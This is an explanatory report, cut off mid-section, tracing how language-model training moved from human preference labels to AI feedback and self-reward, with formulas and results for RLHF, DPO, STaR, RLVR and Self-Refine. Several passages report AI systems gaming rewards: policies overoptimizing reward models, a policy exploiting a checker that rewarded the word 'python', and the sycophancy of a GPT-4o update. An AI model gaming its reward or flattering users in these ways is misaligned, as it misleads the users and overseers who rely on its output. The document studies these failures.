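# From self-critique to self-reward: how language models came to grade their own training

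## Background: where a language model's training signal comes from

In self-rewarding training, a language model learns from grades it gives its own answers. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. In RLHF, paid workers compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they picked. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers handed more and more of that grading to language models, in some methods to the model being trained.

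### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that loss small. Nobody grades anything at this stage, and the resulting model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name and then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further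 training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of that further training. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same loss as before, now computed only on the answer's tokens. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, as reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three limits of such demonstrations. Good answers are expensive to write, a fixed set of them becomes outdated when the criteria change, and for things like tone or creativity no single answer is correct. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing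 an ideal one.

### Comparisons and the reward model

RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognize a behavior they could not demonstrate, such as a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Such systems train for hundreds or thousands of hours, so people could not score everything the system did. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the scores. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions.

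That second network is the reward model, also called a preference model. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model started as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties that number to a person's choice:

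$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the person preferred (w for winner), $y_l$ the loser, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for response $y$. $P$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training the reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all the pairs.

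The human signal that later methods were designed to replace was noisy from the start. The formula implies that judges' mistakes vanish as the gap grows, but people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one judgment in ten was random. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers outside their training data.

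### Training against the reward

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model under training seen as a distribution over responses, samples a response to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

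$\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its weights. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the prompts and, in the first term, also over the policy's responses to each prompt. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy favors responses the reference would rarely give. $\beta$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. The reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

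*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are still meaningful.

### One pair, with numbers

Liu and colleagues use a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models' answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The scores that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

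Suppose an untrained reward model scores Zuma 0.5 and Ramaphosa, the person's choice, 0.1. The gap is −0.4, so the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to that choice, and the loss is 0.91. Training moves the scores to −0.5 for Zuma and 1.5 for Ramaphosa. The gap is then 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

Suppose these are the only two possible responses, the reference model answers "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that always answered "Ramaphosa" would earn a reward of 1.5 minus a penalty of $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$, for a net of 0.58. The best policy gives that answer 83% of the time. Its average reward is only 1.16, but its penalty is 0.39, so its net is 0.77. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best share rises to 97%. With $\beta$ at 4, it is 52%, much closer to the 40% where the model began.

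### Skipping the reward model

That 83% comes from an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation around. Solved for the reward, it gives $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

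$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now over preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. The other symbols mean the same as before. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training.

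In the example, the policy starts out equal to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. When the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 83%, the logarithms are $\log(0.831/0.4) = 0.73$ and $\log(0.169/0.6) = -1.27$. The gap is 2 and the loss is 0.13, the same as the reward model reached. Training on this pair alone would continue to widen the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only pairs with the opposite preference or the end of training limit it. The loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is poorly understood.

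These formulas require only a winner and a loser, and they can be computed the same way whether a person or a coin flip picked the winner. This makes the human labeler easy to replace, but nothing in the formulas shows whether the replacement is a bad one.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* demonstrates it with a series of policies optimized increasingly strongly against an early reward model. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and under the strongest optimization the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Even the later reward models were biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening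 it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 63% of the time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more closely. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained and tested smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. When they trained a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but the KL penalty did not. It stopped the policy earlier along the same curve,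 much as ending the run early would have, so in these experiments it limited the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert credits the penalty with more.

The problem also occurs in released products. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it weights supportiveness more heavily than accuracy.

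### Why look for a substitute

Cost is the most obvious reason to get preference labels from language models instead of people. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. Human labels also take longer to collect. A small contract costs around half a million dollars and might run for six weeks, with much of the early data going to waste, and buyers have to book labelers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

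Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) raised a different problem in *Constitutional AI*. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and even when a company publishes them, no one can read through them and work out what goal they express together. Changing the goal means collecting new labels. Their team at Anthropic had run into this problem when crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the resulting assistant could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation.

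People are also poor judges of some tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that in an earlier project, labelers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Written instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback raised agreement between labelers and researchers to 77%, even though the summaries were shorter than 48 tokens. Bai and colleagues were thinking of work at or beyond human level, where no amount of coaching would be enough. They argued that AI supervision may work if the supervisor's ability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with the intended goals. They also warned that AI supervision could obscure how decisions get made.

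Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The difference matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias.

### What the model takes over, and what stays outside

A language model can take over part of the human's job in several ways. In self-critique, the model comments on its own response and may rewrite it, though the comments need not be used in training. In AI feedback, a language model picks the winners or gives the scores used in training, and reinforcement learning from this feedback is called RLAIF. The judge can be a larger model, an older one or a frozen copy. Constitutional AI, which replaces human labels for harm with written principles, uses both self-critique and AI feedback. Self-reward is a narrower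 case in which the judge is the model being trained, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. Every update to the policy therefore also changes the judge, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies stayed fixed while the policy was trained.

An external anchor is anything that steers training but does not come from the model being trained. Even a self-rewarding model depends on one. Pretraining text qualifies, but every method uses it, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Other anchors can enter training in six places, and this report uses the list of those places to describe each later method. InstructGPT illustrates them, with people providing the anchor in nearly all six.

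1. The prompts, which decide what the model practices on. OpenAI's customers and contractors wrote them.
2. The standard, meaning the statement of what counts as better. OpenAI wrote instructions for its labelers. These put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.
3. The labels, the verdicts on particular responses. The contractors' rankings supplied them.
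4. The answer check: a known solution, or a program that runs the code and tests the result. A reward from such a check is a verifiable reward. InstructGPT had none.
5. The judge's weights, the parameters of whatever produces the score. InstructGPT's judge was a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.
6. The choice of when to stop. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 passes over the demonstrations although the loss on held-out text got worse after the first, because human ratings went on improving. A reward cannot safely make this choice for itself, since a proxy's score can still be climbing after the quality of the responses has begun to fall.

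## STaR: training on reasoning that reached the known answer

When a question has one known answer, an answer key can replace human comparisons, but it doesn't show how to reach the answer. By 2022, researchers knew that language models often answered better if they first wrote a rationale, the reasoning that leads to the answer. Training a model to do this took thousands of handwritten rationales. Few-shot prompting needed only a few worked examples, placed before the question, but it generally did worse than fine-tuning a model on answers alone. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write the rationales and used the answer key to choose among them.

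### The loop

1. The researchers take a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples that include rationales.
2. The model reads the worked examples and then a new question, and writes a rationale and an answer. It always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each question gets one attempt.
3. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the attempt only if they match.
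4. For each failed question, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and marks "grocery cart" as correct. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it joins the training data with the hint removed, as if the model had found it unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything they kept. They start from the original each time to avoid overfitting.
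6. The fine-tuned model returns to step 2, and the loop runs until accuracy stops rising.

Without step 4, questions the model cannot solve never enter the training data, and progress ends when the model stops solving new ones.

STaR's training loop adapts expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced for the board game Hex. In that method, a slow tree search finds good moves, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides a better search. STaR has no search, and its set of correct answers stays fixed as the model improves.

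Most of STaR's external anchors come from the dataset, which supplies the prompts and the answers that serve as both the standard and the answer check. Nobody labels individual rationales, and there is no judge model. The researchers decide when to stop. The worked examples are also an outside influence, since keeping them in the prompt held later rationales close to their style.

### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

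Let $\hat r$ be the rationale and $\hat y$ the answer that model $M$ produces for question $x_i$, whose known answer is $y_i$. The reward is the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y_i)$, which is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The total expected reward is

$$J(M) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r,\hat y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y_i)\big]$$

To raise $J$, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases $J$ fastest. Only the probabilities $p_M$ depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability is $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The gradient of $J$ is therefore also an average over the model's own outputs:

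$$\nabla J(M) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r,\hat y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat y,\hat r \mid x_i)\big]$$

The indicator is zero for a wrong answer, so the term disappears. It is one for a right answer, which leaves $\nabla \log p_M$, the direction supervised fine-tuning follows when it trains on that text. Deleting the wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest therefore amounts to a policy gradient update, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

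STaR only approximates this. Greedy decoding replaces the average with a single likely output, the model takes many training steps on the same batch, and the rationalized examples come from a model that was given the answer.

### Results on GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five answer options each, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

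| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | not reported |

On a third task, adding two numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, while a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without rationales reached 76.3%. One round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

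With the same model and the same answers, training on self-written reasoning beat training on answers alone, even though STaR had usable rationales for only part of the training set. That comparison still matters, although the scores are outdated and a model that solves a tenth of grade-school problems has no practical use. The case for rationalization was weaker. It added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but 0.6 on GSM8K, where it supplied only 0.5% of the training data. The loop also needs a model that already beats chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic.

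### Right answers from bad reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right one time in five, and simple tricks such as matching words by meaning reach about 30%. Suppose GPT-J reliably answered some questions correctly and guessed evenly on the rest. Its few-shot score of 36.6% would then mean that it reliably answered about 21% of the questions, and that 43% of the rationales passing the filter came from lucky guesses. At 72.5% accuracy, the share of lucky guesses would be about 9%. On this rough model, the data are very noisy in the first round and get cleaner as training goes on.

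Zelikman and colleagues print some of the rationales that passed the filter. In one question, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to pick where the small dog was likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree", which was correct. In runs whose training data included hints, the model learned to copy the hinted answer. For example, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports and then answered "train station". Even when a rationale is sensible, the filter can't show that it produced the answer, because the model could have settled on an option first and justified it afterward.

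There is some evidence that the reasoning improved anyway. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing rationalization with more attempts sampled at a higher temperature, which gives less probable tokens a better chance. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without rationalization. The more varied attempts produced more right answers by accident, and on addition the written working became nonsensical.

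### Many samples, and a use for the failures

The next year, a team at Google DeepMind got the opposite result with rationalization. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped it because in early experiments it led to many more right answers with wrong reasoning. They sampled 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on the coding set APPS, at a temperature of 0.7. Neither team ran the other's setup, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The Google models, from the PaLM 2 family, were much stronger than GPT-J, and the answer to a competition problem is harder to guess than the answer to a five-option question.

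The team called its method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates two steps. The first step finds the best distribution to train on, which is $q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the model's own distribution with the failures removed and the rest scaled up, so sampling from the model and discarding the failures draws from it. The second step fine-tunes the base model on those samples. If both steps were exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success would not decrease.

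That guarantee covers only the training problems. On MATH, three rounds raised the larger model's accuracy by about 6 points to 41.9%, while one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered test accuracy even though training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues also found that the model's solutions made better training data than human ones when they used one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so MATH questions. The method still needed an external reward function and people to collect the problems.

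Both methods throw away failed attempts. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a second model, a verifier. It paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem and used the DPO loss to train the verifier to prefer the right one. At test time the main model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in coding than with earlier methods. Part of that gain comes from extra computation, because V-STaR chose from 64 candidates while the STaR baseline gave one answer. But the verifier also beat a majority vote over the same number of candidates. Every right-or-wrong label came from an answer key or a test program. Letting the verifier help select training data as well brought no substantial gain.

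Training on incorrect reasoning as well as correct reasoning turned out to matter more where guessing is easy. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied the STaR loop to an LLM judge, which reasons about two responses and then names the better one. Preference labels served as the answer key, so random guesses would pass the filter half the time. Zelikman and colleagues had warned that such two-way choices would yield many poor rationales. Fine-tuning on only the correct judgments left accuracy at 67.4%, compared with 67.8% before training. Training with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments raised it to 73.9%. Rationalized judgments, which are written with the answer in view, did about as well on similar data but left the judge worse than the untrained model on a different benchmark. Mahan and colleagues suspect that such rationales differ too much from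 what the model would write on its own.

### Verifiable rewards in reasoning models

*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the current form of the idea its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is still 1 or 0 from an outside check, but the policy updates continuously instead of in a few large rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no demonstrations. For each question it wrote 16 responses. A program checked the final answer or ran the code, with a further reward for correct formatting. Each response then received an advantage, a measure of how it compared with its group:

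$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Counting only the reward for correctness, if 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training therefore makes the wrong responses less likely, whereas STaR discards them. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Rationalization was meant to avoid this problem in STaR.

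R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in long training runs. It acknowledged that tasks such as writing have no reliable check, and that scaling up this kind of training for them remained unsolved.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors in RLVR, reports that most open reasoning models relied on the method by October 2026. Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often over formatting. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs. The survey finds that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions,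 and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because a policy can learn to produce a rewarded word but can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

Weak tests can also make training look more effective than it is. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed stricter tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The reward during training was about 8 points higher with the weak tests than with the stricter ones, but Gupta and Joshi report almost no difference on held-out problems.

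Even a perfect answer check can accept flawed reasoning, as STaR's filter could. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct responses from a range of models. Rewarding those responses speeds up early learning but can later entrench unreliable reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from physics in which a model misread two facing south poles as attracting each other and still chose the right option. To address this problem, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reverses STaR's filter and trains on failures, on the grounds that a failed check is evidence of a mistake, while a passed check does not rule one out.

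The original loop is also still in use. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran it on medical exam questions and found that it collected too many easy examples and too many long-winded ones. Even their largest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of roughly 8,300 questions. To address this, they search failed attempts for a point where the model had already reached the right answer, cut the reasoning there and have the model answer at once. They describe this kind of training as free of external supervision, but it uses the answer key both to filter attempts and to decide where to cut.

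All these methods need questions whose answers somebody knows or can test. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had suggested a way to run STaR without known answers, though they did not try it. The model would answer each question several times at high temperature, and STaR would treat its most common answer as correct.

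## Self-critique without self-reward: OpenAI's critique models and Self-Refine

Two teams used language models to criticize text without turning the criticism into a reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to write critiques that would help people judge summaries, which have no answer key but can still be criticized. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model criticize and rewrite its own output without any training.

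### Training a model to criticize summaries

Each task asked for a summary of one aspect of a passage. In one example, a story describes a quiet king named Steve, and the summary of its setting mentions a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, Minecraft. Labelers supplied the training data in three rounds:

1. They wrote questions about passages and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on the answers.
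2. They criticized that model's summaries and wrote improved versions. A summary that drew no critique counted as flawless.
3. They judged whether a newer model's critiques were valid and helpful.

The final models learned all these tasks together through supervised training on the labelers' work. The summarization data included about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 verdicts on whether a summary had a flaw, and 42,000 judgments of critiques. A single model could therefore write a summary, estimate the probability that it had a flaw, and critique it. People supplied the prompts, the standard and the labels, and the model's training used none of its own verdicts.

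### How much the critiques helped readers

Saunders and colleagues then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. The summary came from the model, a person writing in good faith, or a person who had planted a subtle flaw. In half the cases the labeler also saw up to eight critiques by the model.

Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor flaws, and labelers might have accepted complaints that only sounded plausible. But the critiques did help them find real flaws. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who planted the flaws, and so knew what to look for, also judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, close to the 73% for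 unassisted ones.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. The researchers also wanted to know whether the critiques contained everything the model could tell about a summary. They compared three abilities on one scale. The model writes two summaries for the same question, and each ability corresponds to a way of picking one:

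- Generation (G) picks at random.
- Discrimination (D) picks the summary to which the model gives the lower probability of having a flaw.
- Critique (C) has the model criticize both, and picks the one whose critique a person finds less serious. An invalid critique counts as not serious.

One measure of success is how often people prefer the picked summary to one chosen at random from the same two. Random picking scores 50%, and perfect picking scores only 75% because half the time both summaries are the same, which counts as a tie and scores 50%. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. To use invented numbers, if picking by the model's probabilities scores 62% (D) and picking by its critiques scores 57% (C), the gap is 5 points, and the probabilities carry information that the critiques lack.

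Both D and C beat random picking, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. For summaries, D also beat C, by about the same amount in small and large models. Among tasks where a program could check the answers, D beat C on 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but C beat D on addition and reading comprehension. D's lead on summaries is more convincing because the method somewhat favors critiques, since a person discards the bad ones and the model can try out complaints it has little confidence in.

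A model can register that a summary is flawed without stating the flaw for several reasons. The probability it assigns may rest on something other than a flaw, such as the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often drew criticism, as Saunders and colleagues suggest. The model may also recognize a flaw without being able to explain it, just as people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to say how. Any statistical cue can improve its yes-or-no estimate, but it learned to write critiques by copying people, so it is unlikely to write one that no labeler would have written. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model had identified a particular flaw and left it out.

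More direct evidence came three years later from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the mistake appears in its own reply. For example, a model that corrected 80% of mistakes in the user's message and 28% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could correct the mistake but usually didn't when it appeared as their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%.

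Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data. In the standard conversation datasets, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, and they may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

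### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine uses one model, $\mathcal{M}$, and three prompts. For an input $x$, with $\|$ meaning that one text follows another:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$
$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$
$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The model writes a first version $y_0$, then feedback $fb_0$ on it, then a new version $y_1$, and so on. When it rewrites, it sees all earlier versions and feedback. In one example, the first version is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. In its feedback, the model calls this slow and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which it uses in the second version. The process stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.

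No weights change, so there is no training for an external anchor to constrain. The researchers still supply the standard through worked examples in the feedback prompt, and they limit the number of rounds.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. The table gives GPT-4's results in percent.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
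| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Text containing 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures add up to 100 because they come from a direct comparison, in which the refined reply won about three times in four. The researchers judged tasks of this kind without knowing which output was which. GPT-4 also judged them, so it was sometimes judging its own revisions. Tasks scored by running a program or checking an answer leave less room for bias, and they show smaller gains.

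The quality of the feedback affected the results. When reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without any. When making code faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions. In a sample of 35 failures in code and mathematics, the model had misapplied good feedback in only 6% of cases. In the others the feedback was wrong, usually because it proposed an unsuitable fix.

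On math problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the loop had almost nothing to work on. The researchers then used the answer key to decide when the model should revise. GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing from the ordinary loop, rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, because it could fix some of its mistakes once the answer key had identified which answers were wrong.

### The dispute over unaided self-correction

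Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that such gains came mostly from using the answer key. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. When they used the key to stop the loop at the first right answer, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Without the key, it fell to 38.1% after one round. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%, though on a sample of only 200 questions.

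The answer key keeps the model from changing right answers and, on a multiple-choice question, rules out an option each time the model is wrong. If a model started at 75.8% on five-option questions and guessed among the untried options whenever it was wrong, it would score 87.9% after two more tries. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA could therefore have come from guessing.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was right. A request to find problems may also lead a model to abandon a good answer. In the first round, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell by half a point when the model was told to verify its answer and by 3.5 points when it was asked to report serious problems. None of the wordings the researchers tried produced a gain.

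They also reexamined Self-Refine's task of using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt had not clearly asked for all of the concepts, but the feedback step looked for missing ones. In their replication, the loop raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. A first prompt that asked for all of the concepts reached 81.8% without the loop, and adding the loop lowered this to 75.1%. So on this task, the loop had been making up for a vague instruction. Another objection is that these methods call a model several times, which should beat a single call anyway. When copies of a model debated GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. Madaan and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by comparing one refined output with four unrefined ones, and people still preferred the refined output.

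The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Self-Refine barely improved results in mathematics either, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may work for style and safety, where a model can judge its responses more reliably.

### When the scores rise and the writing doesn't

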